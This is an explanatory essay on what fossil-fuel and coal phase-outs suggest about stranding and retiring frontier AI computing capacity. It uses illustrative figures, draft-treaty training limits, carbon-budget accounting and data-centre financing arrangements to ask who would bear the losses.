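# What fossil-fuel and coal phase-outs teach about retiring frontier AI computing capacity

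## What it means for AI capacity to be stranded or retired

A stranded asset loses value earlier than its owner expected because rules, technology or demand changed. Since 2011, writers on climate finance have applied the term to coal mines, oil fields and power stations whose owners counted on decades of income that climate policy may cut short. It also fits AI capacity, meaning the chips, data centres and power connections that companies use for AI computation. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion building this capacity in 2026, by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate, part of it with borrowed money. If governments agreed to limit the training of the most capable AI models, some of that capacity would be worth less than its owners and lenders expected. Governments have closed profitable fossil-fuel plants before, most elaborately in Germany, and their experience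 offers an imperfect guide to how winding down AI capacity might go.

### One coal plant, one data centre

In a hypothetical case, a coal plant cost $1.2 billion, and its owner expects it to run for 40 years and writes off $30 million a year. After 25 years, when the plant's book value (its value in the owner's accounts after depreciation) is $450 million, the government orders it to close. The owner recovers $50 million from scrap and land and loses the other $400 million.

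The data centre holds $1.2 billion of AI chips, which the owner expects to use for five years. After two years, their book value is $720 million. A new law then forbids the owner to train frontier models on them, but customers will still rent them for other work. If that work makes the chips worth $500 million, the loss is $220 million. All these figures are illustrative. A coal plant makes one main product, so an order to stop making it leaves the plant with little value. AI chips have other uses, so the size of the loss depends on which uses stay legal and what customers will pay for them.

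Competition and falling demand can strand AI capacity, as can regulation. In the United States, cheap shale gas did more than environmental regulation to close coal plants, according to TMIA's *These 15 Coal Plants Would Have Retired. Then Came AI and Trump*, in which the economist David Lindequist credits the fracking boom with making the phase-out possible. AI chips face the same risk whenever a manufacturer releases a faster generation. Heatmap warns that a sudden change in investor sentiment would strand data centres as their lease revenue disappears, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) raises the same possibility for chips.

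The subject here is a government's choice to limit training, including the date, the scope and any payment to owners, rather than events that no government chooses, such as a fracking boom or a market crash. In practice, policy and the market can both reduce the value of the same chip. Customers may already be moving to a newer chip when the law bars an older one from training, and a government that pays for the whole drop in value is then also paying for obsolescence.

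### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Frontier training is the computation that creates the most capable AI models. A model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' questions, with its parameters fixed.

A treaty needs a more precise definition than that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty that defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning an old model and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments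 to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Training a model and running it for users, called inference, both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips do fast. A company can therefore train a model on a cluster in March and serve customers from the same cluster in April. But in a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results, whereas a much smaller group can answer a user's question. Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth between chips, so chips connected by slow cables could run models but could not practically train them. The distinction is somewhat less sharp in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the run producing attempts, which is inference.

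The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23. These ceilings are low, below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

A big data centre could finish the largest run allowed under the ceiling, 10^24 operations, in under three hours. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its yardstick, performs about 10^15 useful operations a second at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format. A cluster of 100,000 performs 10^20 a second, so it would reach the ceiling in 10,000 seconds. To keep the machines busy after that, the owner would need a long queue of approved runs or some other work.

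### Four degrees of retirement

The mildest form of retirement is a freeze on new capacity. Existing data centres keep running and can still train models, so the losses fall on companies with half-built sites, signed leases and chips on order. Owners of finished data centres may even gain, because a freeze makes their capacity scarce. Senator Bernie Sanders has announced a bill to ban the construction of new AI data centres in the United States. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a construction ban because developers could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing data centres. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes a looser, international version of a freeze. Its governing council, at first just the United States and China, could cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows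 modest growth.

A ban on using existing capacity for frontier training goes further, and it is the core of their draft. Owners keep their chips and may go on running existing models under inspection, so how much value the capacity keeps depends on demand for inference. A Semafor column on "Plan A", a proposal to pause frontier development for a couple of years, argues that today's models could drive years of growth and that this would take more data-centre capacity. That may well be right over several years, but in the first months every owner of a training cluster would be looking for new tenants at once, and rents would probably fall.

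A bigger uncertainty is whether inference will remain allowed. Scher and colleagues would allow it because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing dangerous research by themselves. They write that governments must also control inference if developers have already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by being run. Models have advanced a good deal since August 2025, so a later agreement might prohibit the use that protects owners in the $220 million example.

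Conversion means changing what a site does or who runs it. An owner might slow the network so that the chips can only run trained models, or use the building for ordinary computing. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud, a computing service run for public purposes. The proposal responds to a market crash, but a government could do the same with data centres stranded by a legal limit. The building and its power connection would convert more easily than the chips, which suit AI work but few of an ordinary data centre's tasks.

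Some chips might get no second use. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. The owner still has the hardware, but it earns nothing and keeps ageing.

Physical dismantling is the only degree of retirement that a government cannot readily reverse. Under the draft treaty, owners may destroy chips only under supervision, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. A country that leaves the treaty must give up its large clusters or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the world's existing chips and the factories that make them. A country starting again might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They decided that the benefits did not clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Columbia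 Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* reports that abandoned data centre buildings often stood vacant for long periods with a skeleton crew, and examines the powers of American states and localities to make owners clean up.

### Who wants a limit

Much of the 2026 debate concerns ways to slow AI development rather than a limit on it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and said the world "lacks" these tools (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, so granting their request would not require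 any data centre to stop any of its work.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) gives the reason for asking a government at all: the companies increasingly accept that a slowdown may be necessary, but none can risk slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

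Others want a prohibition. More than 50,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute letter against developing superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. MIRI is still promoting its treaty, and its *Summary* (2026) repeats that the treaty would cover any cluster larger than 16 H100s. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that constraints on frontier development can be verified and independently audited.

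The Trump administration takes the opposite position. In late September the president vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and six companies signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the commitment states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways.

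By late November 2026, no government appears to have adopted a binding limit on frontier training. American restrictions have limited access to finished models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. Several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model's release or use in narrow circumstances, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), whose summary mentions no cap on training.

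International texts are no stricter. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that the France-led November declaration is non-binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the United States nor China has signed it. The United States did sign the San Francisco Declaration that month, but The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes it as a commitment to protect AI technology and its supply chains. The rest of this discussion of retiring AI capacity is therefore planning for a law that does not yet exist.

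### If one joint project does all the training

A limit need not stop frontier training everywhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sketches a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI, alongside a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. If governments went further and allowed frontier training only inside such a project, a company outside it would own working chips that it could no longer use for their most valuable purpose. It could use them to serve existing models, or try to sell or lease them to the project, which could offer a low price because it might be the only lawful buyer for training. Coal offers no close parallel, because a government that ends coal power ends it for every operator, whereas here the company's former rivals would continue the banned activity. The excluded owners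 would therefore have a stronger case for payment than owners under a general ban.

### What the drafts offer owners

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they write very little about how to pay for them. Chips stay in private ownership. For the United States, they suggest that the government could bring chips into monitored sites under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which lets it seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. They also describe "storage and compensation programs", in which governments buy chips outright or offer owners inducements, such as subsidised electricity, to move their chips into monitored buildings. Broken chips would sell for less.

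These payments are mainly a way of finding hardware. The paper rates them very useful for locating clusters of 16 to 100 H100s within a country and somewhat useful at 1,000, but gives no rating at 10,000 and above, where most of the money is. The draft contains no formula, price or fund, and does not compensate owners for income they lose because training has become illegal. An earlier version of the chip article, on the If Anyone Builds It website, also leaves data centres in private hands and does not mention payment, although the owner in the $220 million example lost the money despite keeping every chip.

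No one appears to have applied the experience of coal exits to AI capacity. The closest work is a blog post by Bayesian Investor (2026) that models the immediate effect of an AI pause on the S&P 500 and on the shares of five hyperscalers, the very large companies that own or rent most data-centre capacity. The author calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary" and shows how the results change with them. Even a good estimate of this kind would measure only the loss to shareholders, without showing which chips, leases and loans had lost their value.

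## Counting what a limit would strand

Anyone planning a limit on frontier training would want to know early how much computing capacity it would strand. Climate finance began with the same question about fossil fuels. In 2011 Carbon Tracker, a non-profit that studies the financial risks of climate policy, compared the carbon in the world's fossil-fuel reserves with the amount that people could still burn without dangerous warming. It found that they could burn only about a fifth of the reserves. Researchers took several more years to turn that count of tonnes into a defensible estimate in dollars. A count of chips would also need converting into dollars, which would be harder because a chip barred from training models can still be used to run them.

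### Carbon Tracker's arithmetic

Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon* multiplies each company's reserves by a carbon factor to get the carbon dioxide those reserves would release. It adds up the results for the companies listed on each stock exchange. It then adds the exchanges together and compares the total with a carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given temperature.

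The carbon factor multiplies the energy in a tonne of fuel by the carbon in each unit of that energy and by the carbon dioxide that each tonne of carbon forms when it burns. For example, an illustrative mine with 100 million tonnes of coal, at 25 gigajoules a tonne, holds 2.5 billion gigajoules. At 26 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, the coal contains 65 million tonnes of carbon. Each tonne of carbon forms about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the mine's potential emissions are about 238 million tonnes.

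Carbon Tracker took its carbon budget from modelling by the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, which found that emitting 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2) between 2000 and 2050 would leave a 20% chance of warming by more than 2°C. Emissions in the first decade came to 321 GtCO2, which left 565. Burning the world's proven fossil-fuel reserves, meaning those with a 90% chance of extraction, would emit 2,795 GtCO2, about two-thirds of it from coal. The remaining budget covered 20% of those emissions, and the other 80% became known as unburnable carbon.

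The 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies together held reserves that would emit 745 GtCO2 if burned, more than the world's carbon budget. If every owner could burn a fifth of its reserves, these companies could emit only 149 GtCO2.

The company figures were less reliable than the global ones. Severstal, a Russian steelmaker, ranked first among the coal companies because a data supplier had entered one mine's reserves wrongly. Carbon Tracker deleted Severstal's figure from its list and added a note, but it seems not to have corrected the totals. Subtracting the other 99 coal companies from the printed coal total leaves about 142 GtCO2 for Severstal, nearly a fifth of all the listed carbon. Without that entry, the listed companies held about 604 GtCO2, which exceeds the budget by 39 GtCO2 rather than 180. The error doesn't affect the 20% figure,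 which comes from country-level data.

Two years later, *Unburnable Carbon 2013* (Leaton, Ranger and colleagues, 2013) reported that the 200 largest companies had spent up to $674 billion in a year on finding and developing reserves, $593 billion of it in oil and gas. That was five times what they paid out in dividends. At the same rate, they would spend $6.74 trillion over another decade, and the authors thought much of it would be wasted.

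They also recalculated the budget on other assumptions, including deeper government cuts to methane and other gases, which would leave more room for carbon dioxide. The budget to 2050 rose to 900 GtCO2 for an 80% chance of staying below 2°C, or 1,075 GtCO2 for a 50% chance. Listed companies owned about a quarter of the world's reserves, so their share came to between 125 and 275 GtCO2, depending on which budget applied. They compared this with the 762 GtCO2 the companies then held and concluded that 60–80% of listed reserves were unburnable. Even under a 3°C target, about half of the world's reserves would have to stay in the ground until 2050.

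So the conclusion is fairly robust to changes in the science, but the permitted share still depends heavily on the target. *Unburnable Carbon*, Carbon Tracker's ten-year update (Allen and Coffin 2022), used a limit of 1.5°C. That gave a budget of 320 GtCO2 against reserves that had grown to about 3,700 GtCO2, so owners could burn only about 9%. The permitted share had more than halved in eleven years, largely because governments had become more ambitious. An AI treaty could tighten in the same way, and a count made under its first version would then be out of date.

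### What the tonnes left out

Carbon Tracker called the excess of reserves over the carbon budget a carbon bubble, which suggested that share prices were about to collapse. Yergin and Pravettoni (2016) disagreed in *Do Investments in Oil and Gas Constitute “Systemic Risk”?*. Analysts at IHS, the energy consultancy where they worked, had found that about 80% of the value of most listed oil and gas companies came from proved reserves. Proved reserves were only about a fifth of the oil and gas that the companies had discovered, and companies usually sell them within 10 to 15 years, probably before an energy transition has gone very far.

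Discounting explains most of this. At the 8% rate IHS used, $100 of profit due in five years is worth $68 today, while $100 due in 30 years is worth $10. Losing oil that a company planned to sell in the 2040s would therefore hardly have lowered its share price in 2016.

Carbon Tracker's *Climate Risk and the Fossil Fuel Industry Myopia*, a reply to an earlier version of the IHS argument, made two points. The first is that a fall in demand lowers the price of every barrel, including those a company will sell next year. The second is that oil companies reinvest money from safe old fields in new ones, which moves that value 10 or 20 years further into the future, when policy is more likely to reduce it.

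Events soon supported the point about prices. Between June 2014 and December 2015, during a collapse in the oil price that involved no climate limit, 82 oil and gas companies lost 42% of their market value, or $1.4 trillion. Yergin and Pravettoni cite this as reassurance, because the wider financial system was barely affected. That's fair, but the losses also undermine the idea that proved reserves are safe. The companies lost this value even though, as Carbon Tracker later observed, the low prices had very little effect on the quantity of reserves.

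Yergin and Pravettoni also pointed out that listed international companies have full access to only 7% of the world's oil and gas reserves. States control most of the rest, which private investors cannot lose because they do not own it. This is a good objection to using the figure of 2,795 GtCO2 to describe a pension fund's possible losses, but a weaker objection to the listed total, which Carbon Tracker had calculated separately. States also have a smaller share of production than of reserves. Leaton and colleagues put governments' share of oil and gas reserves at up to 90%, but state companies' share of production at around 60% for oil and under half for gas.

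Carbon Tracker's evidence on share prices was weak. Shell cut its stated reserves by about 20% in January 2004, and its shares fell 10% within a week. From this, Carbon Tracker inferred in its 2011 report that reserves make up about half of an oil company's value. But investors may have sold because Shell had misreported its reserves, regardless of what they thought the missing oil was worth.

By 2018 Carbon Tracker had given up much of its earlier position. Carbon Tracker (2018) wrote that the overhang of fossil fuels "may or may not represent financial risks" and did not imply that most listed companies were materially overvalued. It added that it had never called the carbon bubble a financial bubble. This is hard to reconcile with its 2011 report, in which it compared the carbon bubble to the dot-com boom and the credit crunch and warned that investors would lose the money permanently.

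The $674 billion has a different problem, which is that much of it could not have been stranded. Part of it went on refining and on keeping up production that the world would need under almost any climate policy. Much of the rest would have paid for future projects, which companies could still cancel before spending the money. The Carnegie Endowment's $670 billion of AI spending in 2026 also can't be stranded until it is spent. Far less of it would already be spent if a limit were announced in January than in December, although signed contracts would make some of the later spending hard to avoid.

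### From tonnes to dollars

To estimate the value of stranded assets, researchers had to compare the profits investors expect now with those they would get under a tighter policy. In 2018, *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets*, by Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, made this comparison using a simulation of the world's economy, energy use and climate. Investors' expectations were represented by an International Energy Agency projection. In the tighter-policy scenario, governments adopt policies that hold warming below 2°C, and the cheapest producers, mostly in the Middle East, keep up production as demand shrinks. Mercure and colleagues call this a sell-out, and it lowers the price for all other producers.

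On those assumptions, owners would lose about $12 trillion by 2035, or $4 trillion when discounted at 10% a year. Under the paper's own forecast, in which solar power and electric cars were already reducing demand, the loss fell to $9 trillion, or $3 trillion discounted. So about a quarter of the loss measured against the agency's projection came from technology that was spreading anyway. An estimate for AI would likewise have to subtract the value that existing chips would have lost to newer ones anyway.

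Semieniuk and Holden (2022) worked from individual oil and gas fields (43,439 production assets), each with a break-even price below which it loses money. They estimated the oil and gas prices that investors would expect if governments kept to their current policies, and again if the European Union and East Asia carried out their net-zero promises. Some fields were profitable at the first set of prices but not at the second. Lost profits over 15 years, discounted at 6% a year, came to $1.4 trillion, excluding coal.

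Profit is the right measure of what an owner loses, but it leaves out the revenue that would have paid wages and suppliers. In the same calculation, lost revenue was on average four times as large as lost profit. Allen and Coffin, who also looked only at oil and gas production, estimated that over $1 trillion of assets were at risk, about $600 billion of it in listed companies. Citigroup estimated in 2015 that climate targets could strand up to $100 trillion of fossil-fuel assets, which is more than the world's annual economic output. Citigroup presumably valued the fuel at close to its selling price, without subtracting the cost of extracting it.

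Share prices have not consistently supported either side. Oil and gas producers lagged behind the wider market for several years before the pandemic. Their shares then soared when energy prices climbed in 2022, as Thom Allen of Carbon Tracker acknowledged in Sustainable Investor. The 200 companies in the original study were worth $7.42 trillion in February 2011. Allen and Coffin counted over $7 trillion of listed shares in companies with fossil-fuel reserves in 2022. The two groups differ, so the totals can't be used to measure returns precisely, but the wipe-out that a careless reader of the 2011 report might have expected had not happened. Investors may have doubted that governments would enforce the budget, or expected to sell before it mattered.

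### The same count for chips

A government could apply Carbon Tracker's method to AI by counting chips instead of tonnes. It would multiply the number of chips of each type by their speed relative to an H100, the standard of comparison in MIRI's draft treaty. An owner with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, would hold the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Adding up owners' holdings would give a total for each country and for the world.

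The MIRI draft is hard to compare with a carbon budget because it limits the size of each training run, whereas a carbon budget limits the total that everyone may burn. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the largest permitted run in under three hours, and could do more than 3,000 a year if regulators approved that many. To estimate how much training may continue, a planner has to guess how many runs owners will want and regulators will allow.

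Chips also produce a flow of computing that can't be stored. An hour in which a chip sits idle is lost, whereas coal left in the ground this year is still there next year. The count should therefore be in hours of computing per year.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 100 units of AI capacity, with 40 doing frontier training and 60 doing inference and other permitted work. A treaty allows 10 units of frontier training to continue, so 30 units are displaced, meaning that they lose that use. A planner following Carbon Tracker's approach would report a gap of 30 and call three-quarters of the world's training capacity unusable. But customers who want inference take 20 of the displaced units, so the treaty strands only 10 outright, a third of the reported gap. Those 10 stand idle, perhaps because inspectors could not verify how they were used or because the rent would not cover their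 electricity.

Owners of the 20 units that find new work have to cut rents to fill them, and the tenants of the other 70 working units will soon ask for the same price. If each unit earned $100 before the treaty and rents fall by 15%, the 10 idle units lose $1,000 between them, and the 90 working units lose $15 each, or $1,350. More than half of the $2,350 loss therefore falls on units that keep working, most of which never did any frontier training.

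If rents fall by 25%, the total loss is $3,250, which is more than the $3,000 that the displaced units used to earn. A gap that overstates idle capacity can therefore still understate lost income. How far rents fall depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Inference and other work has to grow from 60 units to 80, which takes a rent cut of roughly 13% if each 1% cut attracts about 2% more use, and about 25% if it attracts only 1% more.

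This is the same pattern as the sell-out, with data centres in place of oil fields. Owners with cheap electricity and efficient chips can keep renting at prices too low for others to stay in business. Customers gain most of what owners lose on the working units, much as oil-importing countries gain in the simulation by Mercure and colleagues. The effect on world output in that simulation is under 1%. A proper estimate for AI would follow the method Semieniuk and Holden used for oil: find the rent at which each cluster breaks even, forecast rents with and without the treaty, and add up the lost profits.

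The objections to the carbon bubble do not all apply equally to chips. The objection that physical quantities don't measure financial losses is stronger, because chips have other uses. State ownership matters less, since private hyperscalers own or rent most data-centre capacity. The objection about timing almost completely reverses. Most unburnable oil was due for sale decades later, so discounting had already removed most of its value. A chip brings in its revenue within a few years of purchase, so a limit that starts soon would cut income that owners value nearly in full. Even at a 10% discount rate, $100 due in two years is worth $83 today. A limit that starts in ten years would strand few of today's chips.

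Stranding may also be less permanent for computing capacity than for unburnable coal, which stays stranded as long as the carbon budget holds. In the example, inference and other permitted work uses 80 units after the treaty. If demand for that work then grew by 12.5% and nobody added new chips, the 10 idle units would be back in use, although their owners would not recover the income lost in the meantime.

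### How much of the stock trains frontier models

The example depends heavily on the assumption that 40 units are used for training. The table below varies that number but still assumes that 10 units of frontier training may continue and that inference can absorb up to 20 more. All the figures are illustrative.

| Units doing frontier training before the limit | Units displaced | Units that move to inference | Units left idle |
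|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

From the first row to the last, the training share triples and idle capacity rises from zero to almost a third of the world's stock. A planner who doesn't know the training share to within 20 percentage points cannot say whether the treaty would leave any chips idle.

There appears to be no public census of how the world's AI chips were used in 2025 or 2026. AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, so outsiders have to estimate this from spending, revenue and the estimated size of known training runs, all of which are uncertain. A good estimate for one company would not apply to the others. A company that develops frontier models may use a large part of its chips for training and research, while a cloud provider that mainly serves business customers may do hardly any frontier training.

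A better survey would still have to define what counts as training. Developers run many small experiments before a big run, and some of these would fall below the draft treaty's ceiling. Research and development spending is therefore a poor proxy for the training that a treaty would forbid, and probably overstates it. The share of computing used for training also changes from month to month, as clusters switch between training and inference. Owners may also have reasons to misreport that share, either overstating it to support a claim for compensation or understating it to avoid inspections.

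Owners should have to report chip-hours by use, starting well before any limit takes effect. In 2011 Carbon Tracker made a similar request, urging regulators to make companies disclose the potential emissions in their reserves and to publish the totals. In 2018 it listed both requests as unmet, and in 2022 its founder, Mark Campanale, wrote that regulators had still not adopted the disclosure rule. Outsiders could still estimate the carbon from the reserves that companies already reported, but they have no comparable public record of what AI chips are used for.

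## Finding who would bear the losses

A count of stranded chips measures the size of a loss but doesn't identify who would pay for it. The company that runs a data centre often rents the building from a landlord, who has usually borrowed the money to build it. A planner therefore has to trace shares, loans and contracts from each site to whoever would ultimately bear the loss. Climate researchers have traced the shares and loans behind fossil fuels, but for AI the contracts matter at least as much.

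### From the oil field to the pension fund

Semieniuk and Holden, who estimated the lost profits of oil and gas producers at $1.4 trillion, also traced that loss to the producers' owners through a network of 1.8 million companies. In their model, each company passes its loss to its shareholders in proportion to their stakes, and the calculation repeats until the loss reaches a person or a government. For example, if an oil field loses $100 million, a company that owns half of it loses $50 million, and a pension fund with a tenth of that company's shares loses $5 million.

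Most of the loss fell on private investors, overwhelmingly in rich OECD countries, and a substantial part reached them through pension funds. Many of the oil fields were elsewhere, and on balance more than 15% of the worldwide loss moved from the countries with the fields to investors in OECD countries. The locations of data centres would probably be as poor a guide to who loses as the locations of oil fields, because investors all over the world own shares in the American companies that use the data centres.

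Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, and any further loss falls on lenders. Battiston, Mandel and colleagues (2017), in *A climate stress-test of the financial system*, followed loans as well as shares. Their network stress test starts with a shock, such as a fall in the value of coal companies, and works out what each bank or fund loses on its own holdings. It then adds what financial institutions lose on their lending to one another. In the simplest version of this method, a lender writes down a loan by the same percentage as the borrower's capital has fallen:

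lender's loss = size of the loan × (capital the borrower has lost ÷ capital the borrower had)

Suppose a fund with $5 billion of capital loses $1 billion, or 20%, on a data centre. A bank that lent the fund $2 billion writes the loan down by 20%, or $400 million. That is 4% of the bank's $10 billion of capital, so an insurer holding $1 billion of the bank's bonds writes them down by 4%, or $40 million. The first loss of $1 billion has led to another $440 million of losses, although nobody has missed a payment.

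This rule is harsh, because a fund that has lost a fifth of its capital can normally still repay its debts. It describes falling debt prices better than defaults, and probably overstates the losses of lenders who hold the debt to maturity.

Battiston and colleagues found that fossil-fuel producers were only a small part of investors' share portfolios. Exposure was large once they included other industries that climate policy would affect, such as electricity, transport, housing and energy-intensive manufacturing. Large euro-area banks had lent these industries an amount comparable to the banks' own capital. Most of those borrowers would keep repaying, so the banks would not necessarily fail. But a planner who looked only at coal and oil companies would have missed most of the exposure. For AI, the wider group would include chipmakers, construction companies and the utilities building power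 stations for data centres.

### The American coal bankruptcies

Five large American coal companies went bankrupt within a year: Patriot Coal, Walter Energy and Alpha Natural Resources in 2015, then Arch Coal and Peabody in 2016. Several of them had borrowed heavily around 2011 to buy rivals, when steelmakers were paying high prices for coal. Prices then collapsed, and the companies lost much of their business with power stations to cheap shale gas. Peabody, the largest, owed about $10 billion when it filed for bankruptcy.

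The failures did not spread to the financial system. Shareholders lost nearly everything, and many lenders exchanged their claims for shares in the reorganised companies, which kept most of their mines running. Peabody's debts were less than a thousandth of the assets of American banks, and banks held only part of that debt. Investors also had several years to adjust, because coal shares had been falling since 2011. Thousands of retired miners also stood to lose health benefits that their employers had promised, and in 2017 Congress agreed to pay for those benefits with public money.

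Debt issuance tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article about the US Federal Reserve's November report. That is nearly 70 times what Peabody owed. But the biggest AI borrowers are much stronger than Peabody was. Amazon or Microsoft could lose its income from AI and still have a very large business. An AI developer, or a small cloud company that only rents out chips, has much less to fall back on. Its lenders are in roughly the same position as Peabody's were.

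### One data centre and five parties

Technology companies could once pay for their data centres out of earnings. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) cites projections that five of the largest will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. (The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of their investment is lower.) So the companies increasingly use data centres that other companies own and finance with debt.

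The arrangement often begins with a hyperscaler signing a multi-year lease on a data centre that hasn't been built. A developer sets up a special-purpose company, whose only business is to own that site, and the company borrows against the promised rent. Lenders accept this because the tenant has an excellent credit rating. They can generally recover their money only from the site and its income, not from the developer.

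Banks, insurers and private credit funds (which lend directly to companies) each provide some of the money. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found the riskier parts of the debt go to life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit vehicles.

Under American accounting rules, a hyperscaler does not record a lease until it can start using the building. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one large example, Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, owned 80% of the joint venture that built it, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet.

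The lenders also need to know what the building will be worth if the tenant leaves before the special-purpose company has repaid them. A hyperscaler can reassure them with a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if the building is worth less than an agreed sum at the end of the lease. This returns part of the risk to the hyperscaler. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Meta has given such a guarantee in Louisiana but has recorded no liability for it because it considers a payment improbable.

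Suppose a special-purpose company owns a data centre worth $10 billion in today's money. The remaining rent accounts for $3 billion of that, and the building's value after the lease for $7 billion. The company owes $8 billion. Banks have lent it $3 billion and insurers another $3 billion, and both groups have the first claim on its income. A private credit fund has lent $2 billion and gets paid after them. An investment fund holds the remaining $2 billion as equity. The hyperscaler renting the building has guaranteed that it will be worth at least $5.5 billion when the hyperscaler leaves. The hyperscaler also owns the chips, which this example leaves out.

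A new law then forbids frontier training, and the building is worth half as much for its remaining uses. Its use for the rest of the lease is worth $1.5 billion, and its value afterwards is $3.5 billion. The total loss is $5 billion in every case, but the contracts determine how the parties share it. The table gives each party's loss in billions of dollars.

| Party | Rent stays due and the guarantee pays | Rent stays due, no guarantee | Rent stops, no guarantee |
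|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Investment fund | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Private credit fund | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Banks | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insurers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the rent stays due and the guarantee applies, the hyperscaler pays $3 billion in rent for space worth $1.5 billion to it, and later pays another $2 billion under the guarantee. The special-purpose company then has $8.5 billion, enough to repay every lender. Without the guarantee it has $6.5 billion, and the private credit fund recovers only a quarter of its loan. If the hyperscaler can also stop paying rent, the company has $5 billion, and even the banks and insurers lose a sixth of their money.

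The hyperscaler therefore loses between nothing and $3.5 billion, depending on the lease and the guarantee, and the investment fund and the lenders bear whatever it avoids. Someone who knew only that the hyperscaler used the building could not tell which of them would pay.

### Whether the rent stays due

Some commercial leases oblige the tenant to pay whatever happens, while others release the tenant if a change in the law prevents the agreed use. If a lease doesn't cover such a change, a court would have to decide, as California's Supreme Court did in a similar case, *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). In August 1941 a car dealer leased a site in California for selling new cars, and a few months later the government imposed wartime restrictions on their sale. His landlord offered to lower the rent and let him use the site for other things, but he left anyway. The court held that he still owed the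 rent because the site had kept its value for other uses and he could have foreseen the restrictions when he signed.

By that reasoning, a hyperscaler barred from frontier training would still owe rent as long as it could use the building for inference. The public debate about a limit also makes it harder for a company signing a lease in late 2026 to argue later that it could not have foreseen one. The tenant would have a better case if the law banned inference too, or if the lease allowed only training. One old California judgment doesn't settle the matter for other states or countries. Most large leases probably have their own terms on changes in the law, and those terms matter more to a lender than the number of chips in the building.

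A tenant may also be unable to pay the rent it owes. This risk is greater with an AI developer than with a hyperscaler, because much of the developer's expected income may depend on models it has not yet trained. SB Energy is developing a data-centre campus for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to support nine of the buildings with residual value guarantees of up to $105 billion in total. Unlike the guarantee in the example, these cover tenant failure.

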